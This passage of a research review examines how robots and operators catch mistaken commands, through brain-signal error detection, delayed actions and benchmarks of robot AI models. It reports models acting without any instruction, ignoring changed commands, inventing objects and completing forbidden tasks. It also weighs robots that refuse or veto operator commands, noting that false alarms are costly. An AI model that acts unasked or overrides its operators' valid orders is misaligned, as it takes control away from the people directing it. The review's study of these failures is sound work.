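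Another weakness of both the entropy and utility rules is that they trigger a query when the software is unsure, so they don't trigger one when it is confident but wrong. These experiments are also only indirect evidence about checking an operator, because they tested how well software learns to work with a hidden partner, not how well an oracle catches the partner's errors.

### Brain signals

People often know they have pressed the wrong key before anything happens. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* describes an experiment by Rabbitt in which people chose between ten responses and could correct all of their errors without being told about them. Scalp electrodes can detect this awareness as an error-related potential, a voltage change that follows an error the person has noticed. After a wrong button press, a negative peak appears at about 80 milliseconds, followed by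 a larger positive peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds, according to *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters*.

A person's own slip is one of several triggers of error-related potentials. Pires, Castelo-Branco and colleagues (2022), in *Error-related potentials*, also list learning from feedback that a choice was wrong, watching another person or machine make an error, and seeing a brain-controlled device do something unexpected. A robot that uses these signals must therefore determine whose error the operator has noticed. If the robot lurches because of a motor fault, undoing the operator's last command will not help.

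The best results come from simple tasks. The review *Errare machinale est* describes an experiment by Parra and colleagues in which seven people answered questions about images by pressing a key. The software recognised errors from single responses with 91% accuracy. When it corrected the responses automatically, the error rate fell in five people, by 21% on average. In another study, 16 people used a joystick, and the software identified more than 87.5% of both the wrong and the right responses.

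Errors were much harder to detect in typing. The software detected 69% of wrong keystrokes, but it also flagged almost half of the correct ones. The participants had made errors in fewer than 4% of their keystrokes, so the software had few examples to learn from, as it would with a careful operator.

In *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz, 2019), 15 people steered a robot arm towards a target by continuously moving one hand. In 30% of the attempts, the robot suddenly stopped and lifted its hand. The software detected 70% of these events, and 86.8% of the normal attempts passed without a false alarm. The robot made the errors, so the study does not show how well the software would detect an operator's slips. The participants also never experienced the false alarms, because the researchers did not let false alarms affect the robot.

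At the same rates, if an operator got 20 commands in 1,000 wrong, the software would flag 14 of the wrong commands and 129 of the right ones. A robot that reversed every flagged command would undo about nine right commands for each wrong one. A robot that only paused would waste less, but it would still pause 143 times.

The signal also takes time to read. The software in the robot-arm study was trained on brain activity recorded up to three quarters of a second after the error. In that time, a vehicle moving at 0.6 metres per second travels 0.45 metres. It then needs another 0.36 metres to brake, so it could stop before a ledge 1 metre away but not one 0.8 metres away.

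Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, found 13 studies of people working with robots, all in laboratories. Average detection accuracy ranged from 54% to 87.2%. In one study, participants who did mental arithmetic while controlling a robot arm produced weaker error-related potentials when it stopped unexpectedly. In another, boredom had a similar effect. The method would therefore work least well for people who are likely to make errors, such as an overloaded rescuer or a bored night-shift supervisor.

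The study at the bottom of that range had one of the best outcomes. A supervisor watched a robot choose places to drill, and when the software detected an error signal, the supervisor could correct the choice with a hand gesture. The robot ended up with the right target 97.3% of the time, although the brain signals alone were only 54% accurate. The gestures probably account for much of the difference. Brain signals may be more useful as a prompt to look again than as a reason to reverse a command.

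An operator who has not seen the ledge does not notice the error, so their brain produces no error signal until the vehicle starts to tip.

### Delayed, staged and reversible actions

If people notice their own slips so quickly, a robot can simply give them time to withdraw the command. Suppose 2% of commands are slips, each slip that gets through costs 500 seconds of work, and operators take one second on average to cancel a slip, with the same chance of doing so at every moment. After a delay of d seconds, a share e⁻ᵈ of the slips remains. The average loss per command, in seconds, is then

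d + 0.02 × 500 × e⁻ᵈ.

| Delay before the robot acts | Slips that get through | Average loss per command |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 s |
| 1 s | 37% | 4.7 s |
| 2.3 s | 10% | 3.3 s |
| 5 s | 0.7% | 5.1 s |

The best delay is the natural logarithm of 0.02 × 500, or about 2.3 seconds. If a slip wasted 50 seconds or less, any delay would lose more time than it saved. Nobody could steer a vehicle that responded to every joystick movement 2.3 seconds late, so it makes more sense to delay only the commands that the operator cannot undo. If one command in 50 is irreversible, the delay adds less than five seconds to every 100 commands.

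A delay, like repeated confirmation, does not help an operator who has not seen the ledge unless the robot uses the time to show them something new. Dividing the action into stages can do this. The vehicle could creep to the edge, stop, tilt its camera down and wait for a second command, so the operator would see the drop before committing to it. A delay or a stage also ends when the operator wants it to, unlike a plain veto, so it cannot create the permanent safety traps that Hornig and Mirsky describe.

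Making an action reversible protects against errors that the operator notices later. A vehicle that goes over a ledge on a cable can winch itself back up if the floor below turns out to be flooded. But reversing the vehicle's movement may not undo its effects on others, such as injuries to a person it landed on.

The nearest experimental evidence for softening an action while it is under way comes from people who control devices through brain implants. In *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, software detected faulty control from motor cortex activity, sometimes before the movement had visibly gone off course. Damping the errors as they developed raised the success rate, especially where control had initially been poor. These errors arose largely because the software had decoded the person's intention incorrectly, so the result may not apply to an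 operator who presses the wrong key.

### Errors that pass every check

The methods differ most in how they deal with missing information and deliberate risk.

| Check | Slip | Missing information | Deliberate risk | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Yes, if the model includes that kind of slip | Only if the model includes the false belief | Only if it breaks the written requirement | None during operation |
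| Rehearsal | Yes | Yes, if the simulator has the information | Shows the risk but does not prevent it | Seconds or minutes per command |
| Surgical monitors | Sudden or clumsy movements | No | No | Almost none, but alarms may come too late |
| Second operator or oracle | Yes | Yes, if they know more than the operator | Yes, if they may refuse | Another person's attention |
| Brain signals | Often, if the operator notices | Not until the result is visible | No | Less than a second |
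| Delay or stages | Yes, if the operator notices in time | Only if a stage reveals the hazard | No | The length of the delay |

Only a second person can examine the reasons for a deliberate risk. This check fails if both people share a wrong belief, for example that the vehicle can survive the fall. No check in the table would then stop them unless someone had written a requirement against taking that risk.

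Checks that rely on the same information can all miss the same hazard. Suppose dust hides a hole in the floor from the vehicle's sensors, and the simulator and the second operator both rely on those sensors. Three independent checks that each miss 20% of wrong commands would together miss only 0.8%. But if 5% of wrong commands involve a hazard that the shared sensors cannot detect, the three checks would miss about 5.8%. A fourth check based on the same sensors would only lower this to about 5.2%. Sending a small drone ahead to photograph the floor from another angle could help more, because it might find the hole.

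## Can robots judge commands, and how do operators react?

A robot must detect a mistaken command before it can question, correct or refuse it, and its objection helps only if the operator responds sensibly. Researchers have tested both detection and operators' responses, mostly in simulators and short laboratory tasks.

Recent tests of robots' judgement mainly involve vision-language models, which produce a written plan from a camera image, and vision-language-action models, which move the robot's arm directly.

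### Planning for impossible instructions

Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested whether planning models would decline instructions they should not carry out. They took 1,250 photographs from five robotics datasets and used templates to write 6,069 defective instructions. Some named an object that was not in the photograph. Others were ambiguous, contradictory, physically impossible or based on a false belief, such as an order to turn off a monitor that was already off. The correct response was to ask for clarification or express uncertainty.

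Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the six main models, declined 39.0% of the instructions, and the worst declined 9.2%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for planning robot actions, declined 16.5%. The models did best when an object was missing (41.3% on average) and worst when an instruction could refer to several objects (2.6%). Larger versions of GPT-5.4 were no better than smaller ones, and more reasoning made the model decline less often. GPT-5.4's most common error was picking one of the possible targets (964 cases), and in another 430 cases it invented a target.

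The test is strict about ambiguity. Someone who asks for "the wooden block" when there are several may not care which one they get, and may just be annoyed by a question. Inventing an object is harder to excuse than failing to ask which block they meant.

Yeke and colleagues changed the prompt to tell two models that they could decline and to show them an example of each defect. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, the robotics model's score rose from 18.2% to 93.6%, and GPT-5.4 Mini's from 15.4% to 88.6%. The models may therefore have already been able to notice many of the defects but defaulted to writing a plan. However, every instruction in the benchmark was defective, so a model that declined everything would score 100%. The benchmark did not measure how many sound instructions the models would decline with the same prompt. Models released since these tests may do better.

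A single photograph often cannot show whether an instruction is impossible, because an object missing from the photograph may be in the next room. *VLN-NF* (2026) therefore tests navigation software that must explore the area named in the instruction before reporting that the object is not there.

### Robots that carry on regardless

*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight vision-language-action models on a simulated robot arm. The researchers altered the instructions for 40 tasks to produce 1,413 defective versions, and compared each model's run on a defective instruction with its run on the original from the same starting position. The models completed 90% of the tasks on average when the instructions were valid, and often completed the original task even when the instructions were defective.

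| What was wrong with the instruction | Runs in which the robot still completed the original task |
|---|---|
| It contradicted itself | 70% |
| It named something that was not there | 64% |
| It described the positions of objects wrongly | 51% |
| It asked for something physically impossible | 47% |

The figures are averages over the eight models, which ranged from 22.5% to 77.2% overall.

A robot that fails to complete a defective task has not necessarily refused it. Hou and colleagues examined cases where a model succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the defective one. On average, the arm still moved 59% to 74% as far towards the original object as in the valid run, depending on the model, and its movements were only 13% to 37% smaller. They call this pattern "failed persistence". A vehicle that sets off towards a ledge and gets stuck on the way would show the same pattern,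 and a test that recorded only whether it went over would count the attempt as a success.

An operator who names the wrong object may well want the usual task, but the robots that did it in these runs probably weren't inferring that intention, because similar models also carry out tasks when nobody has asked for anything. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (October 2026), Jang, Choi and colleagues put six models in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks and gave them an empty instruction. All six moved the arm in every one of 200 runs, and five of them completed some task in 30.5% to 94.0% of runs. Each model tended to do the same one or two tasks, such as putting the bowl on the plate. Two models also received impossible orders, such as "eat the cream cheese". They never held still, and they completed some kitchen task in 61% and 73% of runs.

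The training data help explain this. These models learn from demonstrations that each begin with an instruction and end when the task is done. Some developers also remove the moments when the robot stands still. The demonstrations therefore include no example in which the right response is to do nothing.

The models can also fail to follow a valid command. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene the same and changed the instruction to name another object within reach. In simulation, four models still reached for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of runs. On a real robot, two of them did so in 80.8% and 94.2% of runs. Yet the researchers could accurately identify the newly named object from the models' internal activity, so the models had encoded the change even though it rarely determined which object the arm reached for.

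In Jang and colleagues' kitchen, by contrast, two models followed a switched instruction in 92% and 96% of runs. This is probably because all ten kitchen tasks share one layout, so a model has to use the words to tell them apart, whereas in Jiang and colleagues' simulated scenes it can identify the task from the layout alone. Developers may therefore be able to improve how well models follow instructions by demonstrating several tasks in every scene, but this would not teach a model to stop when the task is impossible.

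These results weaken the case for any design in which the network that moves the arm also decides whether it should move. They also give little support to making the operator's command final, because a robot that ignores a changed order is not obeying the operator. They are less relevant to robots that calculate preferences explicitly, as in Milli and colleagues' model, or to filters that measure the distance to a hazard. The evidence is also narrower than the number of studies suggests, because all three studies of arm-moving models used LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, and tested some of the same models.

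### Teaching a robot to refuse

Jang and colleagues tried three ways of keeping the arm still when nobody had given it a task.

- They added the sentence "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction. It did not stop any of the six models, and it made three of them complete more unrequested tasks. In a fourth, success on valid instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%.
- They compared the model's first planned movements with those it would make for an empty instruction, and held the arm still if the two were nearly the same. With five models, this worked in at least 96% of runs without a real task and blocked no more than 5% of valid instructions. With the sixth, it blocked 22% of valid instructions. One of the tasks it often blocked was the model's favourite, which the model would have started without any instruction.
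- They trained a model on examples that paired meaningless instructions with holding still. It no longer completed tasks in response to such instructions, although in two of three training runs the arm often drifted. But when an instruction named an object that was not there, it still completed some task in 66% to 70% of runs.

The model learned to recognize meaningless instructions, but not to tell whether a task is possible. An operator's mistake usually looks like a normal instruction, so the model would accept it.

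Hou and colleagues also found that prompts were unreliable for models that move the arm directly. They told the models to check whether the instruction made sense and to hold back if it did not. This reduced success on valid tasks more than it reduced completion of defective ones, by 39 versus 21 percentage points for one model and 20 versus 5 for another. Prompts worked much better with planning models, so it seems more promising to have a separate planner judge the command before the arm moves, as Derner's CATWAY program does.

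Specific training has produced higher scores. Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Do What?*, trained a model on matched pairs of valid and impossible instructions so that it could reject the impossible ones and suggest alternatives. According to the project page, *IVA*, it recognised every instruction that named a plausible but absent object, and 97.8% of absurd ones such as "open the top elephant". It succeeded on 42.7% of valid tasks, compared with 38.7% for an earlier model. The difference is within the margin of error, so learning to refuse did not noticeably reduce the model's usefulness. But the tests used the same nine simulated tasks as the training, and the success rate does not distinguish needless refusals from failed grasps.

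A robot that recognises a problem must also be able to stop safely. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, studied models trained not to perform a particular task, such as turning on a stove. Some left the stove alone when they controlled the arm from the start, but turned it on in nearly every run when they took over from another model that had already begun the task. Other models left a forbidden task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding.

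Liu and colleagues instead trained a model to keep its grip and hold still at any stage of the forbidden task. After a takeover, it completed the forbidden task in 1.3% of runs, compared with 99.7% for the original model, and it dropped nothing. On two sets of permitted tasks, it succeeded 97% and 93% of the time, while the original model succeeded 99% and 94% of the time. The developers chose the forbidden tasks in advance, so this method helps a robot act on a known prohibition but not notice a new problem. They also chose tasks in which holding still was safe, but it would be unsafe in other situations, such as under a collapsing ceiling.

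### False alarms when errors are rare

If dangerous commands are rare, most of the commands that even a very accurate check stops will be safe. Suppose 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a check catches 99% of dangerous commands but wrongly stops 1% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 commands, it would stop 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 99 of its 1,098 stops, or 9%, would be justified.

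In general, if p is the share of commands that are dangerous, s the share of those that the check catches and f the share of safe commands that it wrongly stops, then

justified share of stops = p × s / [p × s + (1 − p) × f].

| Dangerous commands | Safe commands wrongly stopped | Stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 2% |
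| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |

The table assumes that the check catches 99% of dangerous commands. Catching all of them would hardly change the figures, because nearly all the unjustified stops come from safe commands. How often the check stops safe commands therefore matters most here, and a benchmark made up entirely of defective instructions can't measure that. The 5% in the fourth row is also the highest rate of needless stops among the five models for which Jang and colleagues' comparison method worked.

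A check can be worthwhile even if only 9% of its stops are justified. It produces about ten needless stops for each dangerous command it catches. If the operator can clear each one in ten seconds, the delay adds up to 101 seconds, which is acceptable if it saves a vehicle. It would not be acceptable if each needless stop ended a rescue. Less disruptive responses, such as slowing down or asking, are therefore better than outright refusal. Judging every joystick movement this way would be impractical because, at ten inputs a second, a 1% rate of false stops would interrupt the operator about 360 times an hour.

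Designers can raise the share of justified stops by having the robot check commands only where errors are likely to do harm. If 1 in 10 "forward" commands given close to a ledge is dangerous, 92% of the stops there would be justified. Safety filters already work like this, because they intervene only near the edge of the safe set. This strengthens the case for a narrow veto over a robot that judges every command. False alarms can also lead operators to switch a system off. One test pilot expected colleagues to turn off collision avoidance after a single needless recovery.

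### When a robot objects

People often give way when a robot protests. In experiments that Briggs and colleagues summarise, participants had to tell a Nao robot to knock over towers of coloured cans. The robot was finishing the red tower when they met it. It knocked over the other towers when told to, but objected to destroying the red one. If the participant insisted, it kept protesting, eventually acted distressed, and complied only after three repeated requests.

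When the robot objected to an order about the red tower, nearly all participants who still had other towers left sent it to one of those instead. Those who came back to the red tower usually repeated the order, but about a third to a half of the participants ended the task before the robot complied. *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014) found no significant difference in effect between objections from a small humanoid and those from a robot of another shape. *When Robots Object* (Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz) reports that the objection did not have to be spoken aloud, so a written one on an operator's screen may have a similar effect.

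This is encouraging for those who want robots to object to bad commands, but the participants gave up a legitimate command because a robot complained. Their task was to knock over towers, including the red one. A hidden person controlled the robot, so its objections did not come from its own judgement. If operators gave way to a third of all objections, justified or not, the check in the example above would lead them to drop 33 dangerous commands and 333 safe ones in every 100,000.

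An operator trying to reach a trapped person has much more reason to insist on a command than a participant in a game with cans. The operator can also check a warning about a drop, whereas the Nao appealed mainly to sympathy. The can experiments are therefore stronger evidence that people notice a robot's objection than that they judge it well.

### The wording of a refusal

In another experiment, Briggs and colleagues showed 58 people videos of a Pepper robot teaching two humans a board game. When one player left the room, the other asked the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to look in the absent player's wallet for money. The robot replied with a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me...?") or a rebuke that called the request wrong. Every participant saw all four combinations of request and reply.

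Viewers found the rebuke much too harsh for the hint, and they liked the robot clearly less after it. They found the mild question too mild for the wallet, but the evidence for this was weaker, and the robot's likeability did not fall in the same way. Briggs and colleagues conclude that a robot that is unsure should choose the milder response.

That suits operator error because someone who has not seen a ledge has done nothing wrong, and "there is a drop ahead" gives them the information they need without blaming them. However, the participants judged videos of improper requests made by other people. Operators may react differently when a robot blocks their own commands, perhaps many times a day.

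The mild reply was also a question, but it did not make the requests seem more acceptable to viewers, as clarifying questions had in earlier work. Briggs and colleagues suspect this is because asking which window to break implies that the robot will comply once it has the answer, while "are you sure you should be asking?" does not. If they are right, a robot can safely question an improper order as long as the question does not imply that it accepts the order. At the ledge, "how fast should I go?" would be a bad question because it implies that going forward is fine.

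### Questions that keep operators attentive

A robot can also ask questions it does not need answered, to keep its supervisor involved. Roy, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *I Need Your Help... or Do I?*, tested this in two online experiments with 264 and 318 people. For eight minutes, participants watched a simulated robot carry cargo around the International Space Station while doing a memory task with numbers. When the robot found a storage berth blocked, it solved the problem silently, asked them to confirm its plan, or asked them to choose between several options. The screen occasionally went blank, and participants had to say which of three berths was blocked, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

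In the first experiment, the robot's plans were always right. In the second, it was often wrong without knowing it.

| Participants' answers about the blocked berth that were correct | No questions | Confirm the plan | Choose an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable robot | 44% | 60% | 62% |
| Faulty robot, easiest memory task | 59% | 34% | 53% |
| Faulty robot, hardest memory task | 38% | 38% | 57% |

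With a reliable robot, both kinds of question made people more aware of the situation without raising the mental workload they reported. With a faulty robot, asking for confirmation did not help, and when the memory task was easy, it left people at about the level of guessing, possibly because the robot's proposal misled them about which berth was blocked.

The kind of question also affected how well people corrected the faulty robot. People who chose between options answered correctly 77.9% of the time and took 8.7 seconds on average, compared with 53.7% and 15.9 seconds for those who had to confirm a plan. The second group had to work out the best option, compare it with the robot's and, if they rejected the plan, answer another question.

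This weakens the case for designs that rely on an operator to approve the robot's proposals, including the simplest version of human oversight, and supports having the robot ask for information instead. At the ledge, "What is in front of the vehicle?" would be a better question than "May I go forward?" The Waymo car in Austin sent a yes-or-no question to Michigan, though nobody knows whether an open question would have led to a better answer. But open questions do not reveal that the robot has misjudged the situation, and an operator who never sees its wrong proposals may trust it too much.

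### Confirming by habit

The faulty robot in the second experiment was wrong about where to put the cargo at least 60% of the time, so someone who approved every plan would have been right at most 40% of the time. Participants scored 53.7%, so they must have corrected some of the bad plans. If the robot was wrong exactly 60% of the time and participants accepted all its good plans, they corrected only about 23% of the bad ones.

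False alarms make it more tempting to confirm commands out of habit. When only 9% of a robot's objections are justified, an operator who always overrides them is right 91% of the time without having to think. Suppose the robot's check flags 99 of every 100 dangerous commands, and the operator confirms a share h of all flagged commands without reading the warning but withdraws the dangerous ones among the rest. Then 1 + 99h of every 100 dangerous commands go through, which is about half if h is 50%.

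Experiments that last eight minutes are too short to show how such habits develop over months. In Fong and colleagues' small study, one driver chose a temperature limit just to avoid further questions, after only a single session. This is only one person, but it gives some reason to doubt that a robot should question every doubtful command. It also counts against the reply that an obedient robot need only warn its operator, because warnings don't inform an operator who has stopped reading them.

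### Relying on the machine

Operators may also pay less attention when they trust the robot to do the work. Lin, Krishnan and Li (2023), in *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 13 people sort objects with a remote robot arm. The participants moved the arm themselves, shared control with the software, or supervised while it did everything. When the software made no errors, supervising produced the best performance and the lowest workload, and people preferred it. But they were less engaged when supervising, as measured by where they looked and how ready their arms were to take over.

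In a second study with the same people, the software made between one and three errors in every six actions. More frequent errors worsened performance and increased workload, but did not consistently change which form of control people preferred or used. A real supervisor might wait days for an error, so neither study shows how many rare errors an inattentive operator would miss, and looking away suggests lower vigilance but does not prove it.

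Both studies concern people who watch for a robot's errors. When a robot watches for the operator's errors instead, the operator may become careless, as Oh and colleagues feared for drivers with a safety filter. If the robot's check misses a share m of the operator's errors, it still reduces the total as long as the operator makes fewer than 1/m times as many errors as before. With a check that catches 99%, operators would have to make 100 times as many errors to cancel the benefit. With one that catches 39%, the best score that Yeke and colleagues found without special prompts, a 64% rise in errors would cancel it.

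A veto over a few well-defined dangers can therefore still help when operators become much more complacent, provided its sensors work and operators know which dangers it covers. If operators also expect it to catch other errors, such as reaching for the wrong medicine bottle, m is 1 for those errors and any loss of care makes things worse.
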